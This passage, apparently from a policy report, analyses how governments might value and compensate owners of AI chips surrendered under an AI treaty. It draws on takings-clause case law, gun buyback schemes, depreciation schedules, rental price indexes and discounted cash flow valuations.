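Straw's argument is a good reason to limit compensation, but it does not explain why guns should be covered and shooting ranges excluded. A dealer with a full stockroom received a profit margin, while a range owner with no stock received nothing for an equally useless building. If a chip scheme paid only for chips, the owner of a specialised data hall could likewise receive nothing for the building.

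Cloud companies might do better in Strasbourg than the gun dealers did. A three-year rental contract may count as an enforceable claim to income, although the customer might no longer have to pay if the treaty made the service illegal. Governments have also restricted the export of AI chips much more than their ownership at home, so a cloud company can argue more convincingly than a gun dealer that it could not have expected a ban. That argument weakens each time a legislature regulates large clusters.

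Australia's federal law was more generous and allowed payments for lost business, but officials never estimated their cost, and the first guidelines were too vague for dealers to use. Ministers approved a proper formula only in July 1997, about two months before the scheme ended. By the end, dealers had submitted 480 claims, and officials had processed very few of them.

### The oil terminals at Manila

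In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the US Army decided to destroy the oil terminals that Caltex and other companies owned there. Its engineers blew them up on 31 December, while the enemy was entering the city. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but it refused to pay for the terminals.

In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government owed nothing more. Chief Justice Fred Vinson distinguished property an army takes for its own use from property it destroys to keep it from an enemy. He relied on an old common-law rule that officials may pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading without paying its owner. Douglas, who had written the opinion on Cors's tug, dissented with Black. He argued that destroying the terminals had helped the war effort just as requisitioned food would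 have, so the public should bear the cost.

*Caltex* would fit an emergency raid on one dangerous data centre much better than a planned collection of small clusters. A government that believed some chips were about to cause a catastrophe could compare them to the burning house. The Army had only days to act, while a treaty would take months or years to negotiate and would set its own deadlines, so a government would have time to organise payments as well as inspections. Even in a raid, the government would probably have to pay for any chips it kept and used.

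American governments can also ban a harmful use of property without compensating the owner, even when there is no emergency. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state owed a brewer nothing after its ban on making beer reduced the value of his brewery from $10,000 to no more than $2,500. The brewer still owned the building, as most chip owners would still own their chips under MIRI's draft.

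### Bump stocks

A bump stock is an attachment that uses a semi-automatic rifle's recoil to help it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the federal firearms agency, the ATF, decided that bump stocks counted as machine guns under existing law. Owners had to destroy them or hand them in by 26 March 2019, without compensation. The agency estimated that Americans owned between 280,000 and 520,000 of them.

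Several bump stock owners sued under the Takings Clause. In *The Modern Sportsman v. United States* (2019), the Court of Federal Claims dismissed one suit because the government had acted to protect public safety and had not taken the bump stocks for public use. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected another on narrower grounds. Congress had banned machine guns long before and had given the agency power to interpret the ban, so owners had always held bump stocks at the risk that the agency would declare them illegal.

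In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that a bump stock is not a machine gun and that the agency had exceeded its powers. This removed much of the basis for *McCutchen*, because the old machine gun ban had never covered bump stocks. But the ruling came too late for people who had already destroyed theirs. Owners generally have six years to bring a takings claim against the United States, so anyone who had not sued by about March 2025 was probably out of time.

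*McCutchen* would not help a government that banned chips under a new law, because the owners would have bought them when no ban existed. But it suggests that Congress could reduce later claims by announcing now that anyone who buys a large cluster will hold it subject to future safety limits. Later buyers would then find it harder to argue that those limits had taken something from them, and they would probably pay less for the chips.

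### Arguments for paying

Under *Horne*, a government that seizes movable goods must pay for them, and an order to hand over or destroy a working chip is much closer to a seizure than to a limit on use. The public-safety argument is also weaker for the federal government. In *Lane v. United States* (2020), a Texas judge refused to dismiss a suit over the bump-stock ban because the federal government, unlike a state, has no general police power and had not identified another power that justified the ban. A treaty would make it easier to identify such a power.

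Chips also differ from the property in these cases because most do ordinary work, such as running chatbots and reading scans. A chip is dangerous only when combined with many others and with particular software. This makes it hard to treat a university's 24 chips as a nuisance that the university should have known it might lose.

The practical argument for paying, that it encourages owners to comply, may matter more than any of these. New Zealand's police set their prices partly to encourage participation. An owner of a small cluster who expected nothing for it would have good reason to hide it or sell it abroad. Compensation is probably cheap compared with searching for the chips. The case for paying nothing is fairly strong when the government only limits how chips are used, but weak when it takes working chips away.

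### A price list for small clusters

A chip list could be much shorter than a gun list, because a few dozen models probably account for most of the chips in small clusters. Chips of the same model are also nearly identical until one wears out, without the large differences in rarity and finish that guns of the same model can have. The list would need a used price for each model and year of purchase, and an adjustment for working order, which an official could measure with a standard test of speed and memory.

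The example chip from the first section had a used price of $12,000, and replacing it with a new machine would cost $15,000. Applying New Zealand's 95% rate to the new machine's price would give the chip's owner $14,250, which is too much for a two-year-old chip. The used price is a better base. The owner would receive the full $12,000 if the chip passes the test, and less if it runs slowly or produces errors.

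For broken chips, which MIRI would buy so that nobody repairs them, the government has to outbid a repairer. Suppose a repair costs $3,000 and works half the time. A repairer could then expect to make

0.5 × $12,000 − $3,000 = $3,000

from each broken chip, so the government would have to pay slightly more than $3,000. This happens to be about 25% of the used price, the same as New Zealand's bottom grade. If repairs worked only a quarter of the time, a repairer would expect to make nothing, and a token payment would be enough.

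The payment for a server's parts should never exceed the payment for the complete server. Otherwise owners would dismantle their servers before handing them in, as KPMG feared gun owners would.

A high list price could also attract chips from elsewhere, and the no-scheme rule makes this more likely. Suppose the list price is still $12,000 when the expected treaty has cut the market price abroad to $7,000. A trader who pays $300 per chip for shipping would make $4,700 on each imported chip, or $47 million on 10,000 of them. Someone with 12 chips could also buy five more to pass the threshold for payment.

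Britain's solution was to pay only for guns that the claimant owned or had contracted to buy by a fixed date. A chip scheme could require an invoice and a serial number from before the treaty became public. Countries would also have to agree on one price list, or owners would move their chips to the country that paid the most.

Some owners, including smugglers, would have no invoice. If the government paid them nothing, they would keep their chips hidden, but if it paid the full $12,000, it would attract imports. A flat $7,000, with no questions asked, would give them a reason to come forward, while anyone importing chips to surrender them would lose $300 per chip. The government would have to lower this payment whenever the price abroad fell.

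Unlike most guns, chips also earn income while their owners wait, so the list price would have to fall over time. With the 3% monthly deduction suggested for British-style valuations, a price of $12,000 would fall to about $5,800 after two years.

New Zealand spent NZ$570 per gun on administration, which was high compared with the guns' value, but a similar cost would be only a few per cent of the value of a $12,000 chip. A chip scheme could therefore afford to test every chip. It could reserve individual valuation for custom chips and unusual servers, and charge a fee, as New Zealand did, to discourage weak claims. It could also base a quick first payment on list price, rather than book value, to avoid repeating Britain's 63-week delays.

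## What AI chips are worth in late 2026

Both a price list for surrendered chips and a court's valuation of a whole cluster need to start from real prices. Most of the evidence concerns three Nvidia models: the A100 of 2020, the H100 of 2022 and the B200, a faster chip from the Blackwell generation that customers began to receive in quantity in 2025. Price figures for these chips are plentiful, but few record an actual sale. Many come from companies that sell price data, broker rentals or trade in used hardware.

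### Depreciation lives

Large owners state in their filings how many years they expect a server to last. The table shows what the book value of a $30,000 chip would be after three years on each company's schedule, assuming straight-line depreciation and no scrap value. CoreWeave is a cloud company that specialises in renting out Nvidia chips.

| Owner | Life of servers | Change | Book value after three years |
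|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2023 | $15,000 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2022 | $15,000 |
| Oracle | 6 years | Up from 5 in 2024 | $15,000 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Up from 5 in 2023 | $15,000 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Up from 5 in 2025 | $13,600 |
| Amazon, for some servers | 5 years | Down from 6 in 2025 | $12,000 |

Amazon raised its depreciation period from five years to six, then cut it a year later because, it said, technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. In the same month as that cut, Meta lengthened its own period by half a year, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Under a rule that pays owners book value, Amazon could receive $3,000 less than Microsoft for an identical chip.

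In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued that the big companies were depreciating their chips over far too many years. He put the chips' useful life at two to three years, in line with Nvidia's product cycle, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. On a three-year life, the chip in the table would already have a book value of zero. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, so he stood to gain if investors agreed with him.

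Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips stay in service that long, and that A100s were still busy. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company had rented a batch of H100s coming off contract to a new customer at 95% of the original price. Burry answered that a chip can be busy without being worth much to its owner.

Rents in 2026 are mostly evidence against Burry's view. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that some customers renewed H100 contracts at exactly the rate they had signed two or three years earlier. (Nvidia's type of AI chip is usually called a GPU, or graphics processing unit.) Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the share of listed A100 capacity with a paying customer rose from 74% to 90% between March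 and September 2026. Over the same months, providers listed 13% more A100 capacity and the short-term rent rose by 20%.

Ornn, which sells rental price data, thinks freely downloadable AI models help keep old chips useful. It calculated that producing a million tokens (pieces of words) with one such model cost $0.12 on a rented A100 and $0.27 on an H100. That model uses only a small part of its network for each token. With a model that uses its whole network for each token, the H100 was slightly cheaper. The comparison combines tests from different set-ups, and Ornn does not show that freely downloadable models caused the rise in A100 rents.

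A life of two to three years therefore looks too short for the A100 and the H100. It's less clear that six years is right for a chip bought in 2026. The A100 reached that age during a shortage, when owners could find customers for almost any working chip, and owners who bought at shortage prices stand to lose more if supply catches up.

### Used chips

No reliable public record of completed sales seems to exist. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) collects resale figures but warns that they are not observed transactions and cannot support conclusions about the whole market.

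Published prices for used H100s vary widely. *Used GPUs for AI*, by Philpot, reports that the price reached $50,000 at the height of the shortage in mid-2024 and then fell sharply. New H100s cost $25,000 to $40,000 throughout, so for a while buyers paid more for a used chip because they could get it immediately. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, by Harrison, puts retired chips of this class at $15,000 to $20,000. Harrison works for HOBI, which helps owners sell old hardware and so has a reason to quote high prices.

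If Harrison's range is right, a six-year depreciation schedule gives a three-year-old H100 a book value close to its market price, or a little below it. In the first section's invented example, book value was two-thirds above market value. The difference shows how much a shortage can raise an old chip's price, though a glut could quickly lower it again.

*AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, casts doubt on whether owners can rely on a strong second-hand market. A buyer of used H100s also needs power, cooling, networking and people who can run them. The companies that have all this are largely the ones that would be selling, so few buyers remain when those companies have too many chips.

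That argument assumed an oversupply of rented chips, which had disappeared by early 2026. In July 2026 a marketplace called Compute Exchange began selling used chips, and it reported requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But the Princeton point still matters for large owners, because an owner who offered 100,000 chips together might find no buyer near the listed price. A valuer would then have to estimate market value from replacement cost or rent.

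### New chips and what they replace

The price of a new H100 has hardly changed. IntuitionLabs' compiled prices for 2026 match Philpot's range of $25,000 to $40,000. IntuitionLabs also lists a complete server with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, at $400,000 to $500,000, or $50,000 to $62,500 per chip.

A B200 cost about $40,000 in late 2025, according to Temple 8 in *The Architecture of the Future*, an investor's blog. Temple 8 expected the replacement cost to rise during 2026 because the chip's memory was getting more expensive. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices for memory were heading for four to five times their level of a year earlier, and that server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. An owner who bought early may therefore have to pay more to replace a machine than it originally cost, which is unusual for computers.

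If the replacement is a newer chip, the replacement cost depends on how the valuer compares the two chips' performance. Nvidia rates the B200 at roughly 2.3 times the speed of an H100. The gap can be wider when the chips run models that answer users' questions. Temple 8 gives about 12,305 tokens a second for the B200 and 3,000 for the H100, a ratio of about 4.1.

| Replacement for one H100 | Working | Cost |
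|---|---|---|
| A new H100 | Middle of the price range, rounded down | $30,000 |
| Share of a B200, by rated speed | $40,000 / 2.3 | $17,400 |
| Share of a B200, by tokens generated | $40,000 × 3,000 / 12,305 | $9,750 |

The third row overstates the B200's advantage because it relies on a very coarse number format that the H100 has no special circuits for. The format is much better suited to running chatbots than to training models. A university that trains models could reasonably insist on the second row, while a company that only serves a chatbot would find it hard to object to the third. If the valuer also took off half because the chips are three years old, the three values would fall to $15,000, $8,700 and $4,900. Late-2026 prices for the B200 are probably higher than $40,000, which would raise the values in the second and third rows.

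None of these figures includes the building. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, a newer Blackwell chip. At that density, a gigawatt holds about 480,000 chips, so Huang's figure comes to roughly $104,000 for each chip with its share of the servers, network, cooling and site.

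### Three kinds of rental index

There is much more evidence on rents, but it is less consistent than it looks. At the start of December 2026, the hourly rent for a B200 ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 across four published indexes. Over a full year, that gap of $2.30 an hour adds up to about $20,000, half of what the chip cost new.

Rental price indexes differ partly because some use the prices customers paid and others use the rates cloud companies advertise. In mid-October 2026, an index of prices paid for the H100 stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, or 29% higher, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index of prices paid covered only neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, so some of the difference may come from the type of seller.

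SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index built mostly from posted prices. Software collects these prices every hour from neoclouds, online marketplaces and the largest clouds. It calculates one price per provider, rejects implausible jumps, and averages the results, giving the largest clouds more weight. For the H100, SemiAnalysis also blends in contract prices from a survey. The table compares the resulting index with the price range for one-year contracts.

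| Period | H100 composite index, per hour | H100 one-year contracts, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Between January and March 2026, contract prices rose by about a third while the composite barely moved. Cloud companies usually keep the price of on-demand rental (by the hour, without a contract) fixed for months, so when demand rises, the chips are rented out before the price changes. By February on-demand H100s had sold out, so new customers could not rent them at the advertised price.

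In an assessed index, specialists look at deals, bids and offers and judge what a standard unit would sell for that day. S&P Global, whose Platts division assesses oil prices this way, launched 16 daily assessments for AI chips on 1 December 2026, according to *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026). They cover four Nvidia chips, with hourly and per-million-token prices for both on-demand service and a cheaper service that the provider can interrupt. Judgment helps where trades are few, but it leaves an owner who disputes the price with less to check than a list of transactions would.

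Of the three, transaction prices come closest to fair market value. They are also the hardest to collect, because most rentals, measured by value, are under private contracts of six months or more. CF Benchmarks (2026), which publishes an H100 index, wrote in July that no single transparent reference price was widely established. S&P's launch will change that only if cloud companies and traders adopt its figures.

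Most of these publishers also have a stake in the market. The trading firms DRW and Jump Trading back Silicon Data, another index company, according to WatersTechnology's *New GPU indexes to provide transparency into AI compute*. Bank of America and Citi have also invested, according to Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, also runs Compute Exchange, which earns money when used chips sell. In a July 2026 piece, SemiAnalysis told lenders that very few indexes besides its own were well built. Companies that sell used chips, and investors who own new ones, gain directly from high prices. Index publishers gain mainly from subscriptions and trading, but describing chips as scarce and valuable helps them sell both.

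If compensation were based on an index, owners would also have a reason to push it up. A cloud company could raise the advertised price of sold-out capacity and lose almost no sales, because it has no idle chips to rent out. The SemiAnalysis method would filter out a sudden jump but might not catch a slow rise, and it gives extra weight to the same large clouds that would file the biggest claims. Using the index from a day before the treaty became public would remove most of this incentive.

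### Shortage, then unsold servers

The typical price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to simultaneous demand for computing from AI agents working through long tasks, video generators and popular open models. Higher server prices also led some cloud companies to delay new clusters, which made existing ones scarcer.

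The B200's rent moved faster, rising from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in mid-April on Ornn's index, as the venture investor Tunguz noted. A scheme that valued chips by their rent would have paid more than twice as much if it had set the valuation date six weeks later. No treaty contributed to the increase, so under the American cases the owner would keep it.

Rents rose more slowly later in the year. In November, the B200's short-term rent was 28% higher than in May, while rents on twelve-month contracts were up 22% and those on two-year contracts 14%, according to Silicon Data figures reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rents for older chips rose less. The smaller increases on longer B200 contracts suggest that customers expected some of the shortage to pass by 2028.

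The market for AI chips may have started to weaken. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply". SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 after Anthropic handed back capacity, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Brokers also told reporters that some AI start-ups had taken on more servers than they needed (The Information, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

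These reports are consistent with the indexes. A monthly figure can be well above May's even if prices fell in the last two weeks of the month, and an index of posted prices would probably show the fall late, as it did the rise. SpaceX's reduced rent was also still above all four B200 indexes. It is too early to say whether the fall in prices will last.

Token prices give some reason to expect the rise in chip rents to end. They fell during 2026 while chip rents rose (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic and cheaper open models explain much of the fall. Customers used more AI, but growth in their spending on it slowed sharply. Rents can rise while token prices fall for a time, because better software can let a developer produce more tokens per chip. But a developer whose revenue grows slowly cannot keep paying more for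 chips indefinitely, so a cloud company's rent forecast depends partly on the future income of the developers who rent its chips.

### The length of the contract

The price of an hour also depends heavily on how long the customer commits. Huang put the revenue from a gigawatt at $40 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors compared this with what builders had disclosed:

| Commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year |
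|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 million |
| Three years | over $20 million |
| Five years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

At 480 chips per megawatt, the first row works out to about $9.50 per chip-hour and the last to roughly $2.30 to $4.45. The cheapest five-year deal barely covers the cost of building, which Cape Fear Advisors puts at $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year over the five years. Some of the gap probably reflects deals signed before rents rose. Some is a discount for certainty, which also helps a cloud company borrow.

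Two owners with identical chips could therefore have very different lost profits. One that rents out its chips by the month can show income of $9.50 an hour but has no guarantee that the rate will last, while the other can prove income of perhaps $3 an hour for years.

The prices of contracts of different lengths also imply a forecast. Ornn estimates that a three-year B200 contract costs 69.1% of the one-month rate for each hour, and a five-year contract 53.8%. If P₃ and P₅ are those two prices, the rent that the longer contract implies for years four and five is

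(5 × P₅ − 3 × P₃) / 2 = (5 × 53.8 − 3 × 69.1) / 2 ≈ 31%

of the one-month rate. The same calculation gives 47% for the H100 and 74% for the A100, whose rent has less left to lose. Ornn's analysts produce these prices themselves, and nobody has to trade at them.

A discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation depends heavily on whether it assumes that rents follow this slope. In November 2026 Silicon Data's index put the rent for a B200 at $7.21 an hour. Suppose a chip is never idle, costs $1 an hour to run and lasts five more years, with a discount rate of 10%. If the rent stays at $7.21, the chip's income is worth about $206,000 today. If the rent instead follows Ornn's contract prices, it falls to 98% of $7.21 in the first year, 55% in the next two years and 31% in the last two, and the income is worth about $103,000.

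Even the lower sum is two and a half times the price of a new B200, but it is close to the $104,000 per chip that Huang's figure implies for a complete data centre. The match is partly coincidence, because the two figures are for different Blackwell chips. Still, it suggests that much of the rent pays for a site that the owner may be able to keep and reuse, as was true of the hypothetical chip in the first section.

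### A forecast that was wrong by nearly half

Silicon Data publishes a forward curve of implied future chip rents, which SiliconANGLE described in April 2026 as the industry's "collective expectation". In November 2025 the curve implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 an hour a year later. The actual rent was $7.21, which is 84% higher.

A DCF valuation magnifies such an error, because running costs stay the same while the rent changes. Let F be the forecast rent, R the actual rent and c the running cost, all per hour and all constant. Whatever the discount rate and the number of years,

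actual value / forecast value = (R − c) / (F − c)

With no running costs, a chip's value at the actual rent is 1.84 times its value at the forecast rent. The ratio rises to 2.13 (6.21 / 2.91) with running costs of $1 an hour and to 2.73 with costs of $2. At a discount rate of 10%, a chip with three years left and costs of $1 an hour is worth about $63,400 at the forecast rent and about $135,300 at the actual rent. If the rent had returned to $3.91 after only one year at the higher level, the chip would still have been worth about $89,700, or 41% more than its value at the forecast rent.

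The discount rate, which the experts at Reko Diq disputed fiercely, matters much less for a chip because its life is so short. Raising the rate from 10% to 20% lowers the $135,300 by only 15%. A tribunal with limited time would do better to examine the rent.

Despite the error, $3.91 remains a valid basis for an award with a valuation date in November 2025, because buyers then expected rents to fall. If a government lawfully took a B200 that month, the owner would have no claim to the later rise. If the taking was unlawful, the *Chorzów* standard would let arbitrators use later information, and the owner could ask for value based on $7.21. The forecast could also be too high. If governments took chips in December 2026 at values based on that month's rents, and the unsold servers marked the start of a glut, taxpayers would overpay by a similar factor.

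A busy futures market would give arbitrators firmer prices to work from, as the copper and gold markets did for the first ten years at Reko Diq. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rents from 5 October 2026. The regulatory review now runs to January 2027. Even a successful contract might not fit every owner, because capacity differs by chip, location and terms. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* raises this problem for companies that want to use the futures as insurance.

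For now, a signed rental contract is better evidence than any curve, but only while it binds the customer. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic and Google allow either an exit or a new price on 90 days' notice once an initial period ends. HSBC estimated that they bring in $22 million to $50 million per megawatt a year, far more than any five-year deal in the table. In a claim for lost profits, only income up to the end of the notice period would count as contracted, and the owner would have to forecast the rest.

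## The bill for one cluster and for the world's chips

Suppose a company bought 100,000 H100s in December 2023 for $31,250 each, or $3.125 billion in total, and surrenders them in December 2026. The price per chip matches MIRI's figure of $500,000 for sixteen H100s. At surrender, the chips could be worth anything from nothing to $3.5 billion, depending on the measure.

The purchase is large but believable. Nvidia sold about 422,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2023, according to Epoch AI, so the buyer would have taken nearly a quarter of them. The buyer would probably have spread them over several buildings, because Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres shows no single site with the capacity of 100,000 H100s until SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 reached that size in September 2024.

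### Book value, resale and replacement

On a six-year schedule, half of the purchase price is left after three years, so book value is $1.56 billion. It is $1.25 billion on a five-year schedule and zero on a three-year one. Book value also depends on the purchase price. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the H100's release price as $34,000, but Epoch AI's sales data are based on an assumed average price of $25,000. At $25,000 per chip, book value on the six-year schedule would be $1.25 billion.

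The best available resale range, $15,000 to $20,000 a chip, puts the value of the cluster's 100,000 chips at $1.5 billion to $2 billion. If the company had to accept 20% less to sell so many at once, it would get $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion.

Replacement cost depends on what counts as a replacement. New H100s at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. Enough B200s to match the cluster's rated speed would cost $1.74 billion, and enough to match its output of chatbot text would cost $0.98 billion. The chips are three years into a six-year life, so halving each figure gives a depreciated replacement cost of $1.5 billion, $0.87 billion or $0.49 billion.

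Several of these figures fall between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, which would make a settlement easier. They are this close in large part because of the 2026 shortage, and they might diverge in a glut.

### Lost income

A discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation needs more assumptions. This one assumes that rent starts at $3.08 an hour, between the $2.74 that customers were paying in October 2026 and the $3.53 that cloud companies were advertising, and falls by 20% a year. It also assumes that the chips are in use 80% of the time, last three more years and cost $0.80 an hour to run. The discount rate is 12%.

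A year has 8,760 hours, so a chip in use 80% of the time earns rent for 7,008 of them. The running costs continue for all 8,760 hours and also come to $7,008. If Rₜ is the hourly rent in year t, the chip's net income for that year is therefore

CFₜ = $7,008 × (Rₜ − 1)

and the chip breaks even at a rent of exactly $1 an hour.

| Year | Rent per hour | Net income | Value today at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
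| 1 | $3.08 | $14,577 | $13,015 |
| 2 | $2.46 | $10,260 | $8,179 |
| 3 | $1.97 | $6,806 | $4,845 |

The total is about $26,000 a chip, or $2.6 billion for the cluster. If the rent stayed at $3.08 for all three years, the total would be $3.5 billion.

Ornn's contract prices for the H100 give some support to the assumption that rents fall 20% a year. At that rate, the average rent in years four and five would be 46% of its starting level, and Ornn's prices imply 47%. The running cost is a guess. Each extra 10 cents an hour lowers the value by $210 million, so a running cost of $1 an hour would reduce the value to about $2.2 billion.

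The choice of rent index matters more. The cluster is worth $2.1 billion starting from the transaction price that EconoTimes reported, or $3.2 billion starting from the advertised one. Rents may also have fallen since October, given the unsold servers that The Information described in late November. A 10% lower starting rent would cost the owner about $430 million.

A buyer who paid $17,500 per chip and earned the income in the table would make about 43% a year. As with the invented chip in the first section, part of that return comes from the site and the customers. The $2.6 billion figure therefore overstates the loss of an owner who keeps both and is allowed to install new machines.

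### When the treaty itself changes the rent

These figures assume that the treaty has not yet affected rents. Suppose it bans some uses, such as large training runs, and the rent halves. The rent would then start at $1.54, fall to $1.23 in the second year and reach $0.99 in the third. The owner would switch the chips off in the third year, since rent below $1 would not cover the running costs. The remaining income is worth about $4,700 a chip, or $0.47 billion for the cluster.

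Halving the rent cuts the value by 82%, or $2.1 billion, because the running costs do not fall with it. That loss is larger than the gap of about $1 billion between six-year book value and the original DCF figure. For an owner who claims lost income, a no-scheme rule that restores the earlier rent could be worth more than winning the argument over which measure to use.

The rule can also work against the owner. If the treaty stopped production of new chips and rents rose by 50%, the same calculation would give $4.7 billion. A court that ignored the effect of the treaty would bring this back to $2.6 billion.

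Under the ban, an owner who keeps the chips loses about $21,400 a chip, even though each would have sold for no more than $20,000. A government that had to pay for lost income would therefore spend less by buying the chips at their resale price. The owner may also be better off if the government takes the chips and pays for them, since a government can often restrict chips without paying anything.

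### The option to switch off

The owner's decision in the third year is a small example of option value. If rents were equally likely to be 50% higher or 50% lower than forecast, each chip would be worth an average of $26,038 to an owner who had to keep it running. This is the same value as in the original forecast, because the gain in the good case offsets the loss in the bad one.

An owner who can switch the chips off avoids a loss of about $101 per chip in the third year of the bad case. That saving is worth $72 today. Since the bad case has a one-in-two chance, the option adds

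0.5 × $72 = $36

to the value of each chip, or $3.6 million for a cluster worth $2.6 billion.

Even $36 may be too much for the option to switch off. An H100 has a maximum power draw of 700 watts, and a data centre's total draw is roughly twice that of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $0.14 an hour. If the rest of the $0.80 goes on staff and a lease that the owner has to keep paying, switching off saves only the electricity. The owner would then leave the chips running at $0.99 an hour, so the option would be worth nothing.

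The option is worth more when rents are more uncertain. If rents could turn out 75% higher or lower, the low case would lose money in every year, and being able to shut the chips down and avoid all their running costs would add about $3,060 per chip. That is $306 million for the cluster, or 12% of its DCF value. An expert who wanted a high figure could get one by assuming a wide enough spread, so arbitrators would need to ask what the spread was based on.

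A claim for billions of dollars in option value would have to rest on something else, most likely an AI product that does not exist yet. Suppose a developer says the cluster gave it a 1% chance of building a model worth $100 billion. The expected value of that chance is $1 billion, but at 0.1% it would be $100 million, and nobody could show which percentage was right. The developer would also have to explain why it could not have rented other chips for the same work. If the treaty banned the model, the developer's loss would come from that ban, whoever owned the cluster.

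### The cluster under each measure

| Measure | Assumption | Per chip | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book value | Six-year life | $15,625 | $1.56 billion |
| Book value | Five-year life | $12,500 | $1.25 billion |
| Book value | Three-year life | $0 | $0 |
| Fair market value | Resale prices for used H100s | $15,000–20,000 | $1.5–2.0 billion |
| Replacement cost | New H100s | $30,000 | $3.0 billion |
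| Replacement cost | B200s, by rated speed | $17,400 | $1.74 billion |
| Replacement cost | B200s, by text output | $9,750 | $0.98 billion |
| Depreciated replacement cost | Half of the three figures above | $4,900–15,000 | $0.49–1.5 billion |
| DCF | Rent falls 20% a year | $26,000 | $2.6 billion |
| DCF | Rent stays at $3.08 | $35,000 | $3.5 billion |
| DCF | Treaty halves the rent | $4,700 | $0.47 billion |
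| Option value | Switching off, rents 50% up or down | $36 extra | $3.6 million extra |

Adding the rows together would pay the owner twice for the same income. The exception is the option's value, which can be added to a DCF figure that leaves it out.

### The owner's rent and the tenant's profit

Adding claims from different companies can cause a similar error. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Anthropic uses it. If a government took a cluster like that, both companies might claim lost income, and each might have a reasonable case.

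Suppose a developer rents the 100,000 H100s at $3.08 per chip-hour, sells the output for $5.50 per chip-hour, and spends $1 per chip-hour on its own staff and other costs. The cluster's owner spends $1 per rented chip-hour, which is the $0.80 hourly running cost of each chip spread over the hours that earn rent.

| Per rented hour | Owner | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $3.08 | $5.50 |
| Own costs | $1.00 | $1.00 |
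| Rent paid | | $3.08 |
| Profit | $2.08 | $1.42 |

The two companies together lose $3.50 an hour. But the developer may claim the $5.50 of sales that the taking stopped, less only its own $1 of costs. That would make its claim $4.50 and raise the total to $6.58. The extra $3.08 is the rent, which the developer no longer has to pay and the owner is already claiming. Over the first year, this double counting would cost the government about $2.2 billion, most of the entire cluster's value.

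Deducting the rent corrects the arithmetic, but the total may still be too high. If the developer can move to another cluster, it loses only the cost of moving and any increase in rent. If it cannot, some of its customers will probably go to a competitor, whose profits will rise. A government that took half of the world's chips could face claims from several developers for lost profits from the same customers.

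The sums at stake are large because the leading developers rent so much computing. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that spending is revenue for cloud companies. If a scheme paid the cloud companies for lost rent and Anthropic for lost sales without deducting Anthropic's rent, it could, at that rate, pay twice for nearly $40 billion a year.

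Chip counts can contain the same error. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were using about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly all of which already appear in the holdings of companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Adding the users' chips to the owners' would inflate the world total by about 14%.

### How many chips the world has

Multiplying the number of H100-equivalents by the price of an H100 greatly overstates the bill for the world's chips, because newer chips cost less for the same amount of computing. A B300, the successor to the B200, costs $43,000 according to Epoch AI's data. It does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so each H100-equivalent costs about $17,000. Google's TPUv7 costs only about $5,000 per H100-equivalent, though that is what Google pays its suppliers, not a market price.

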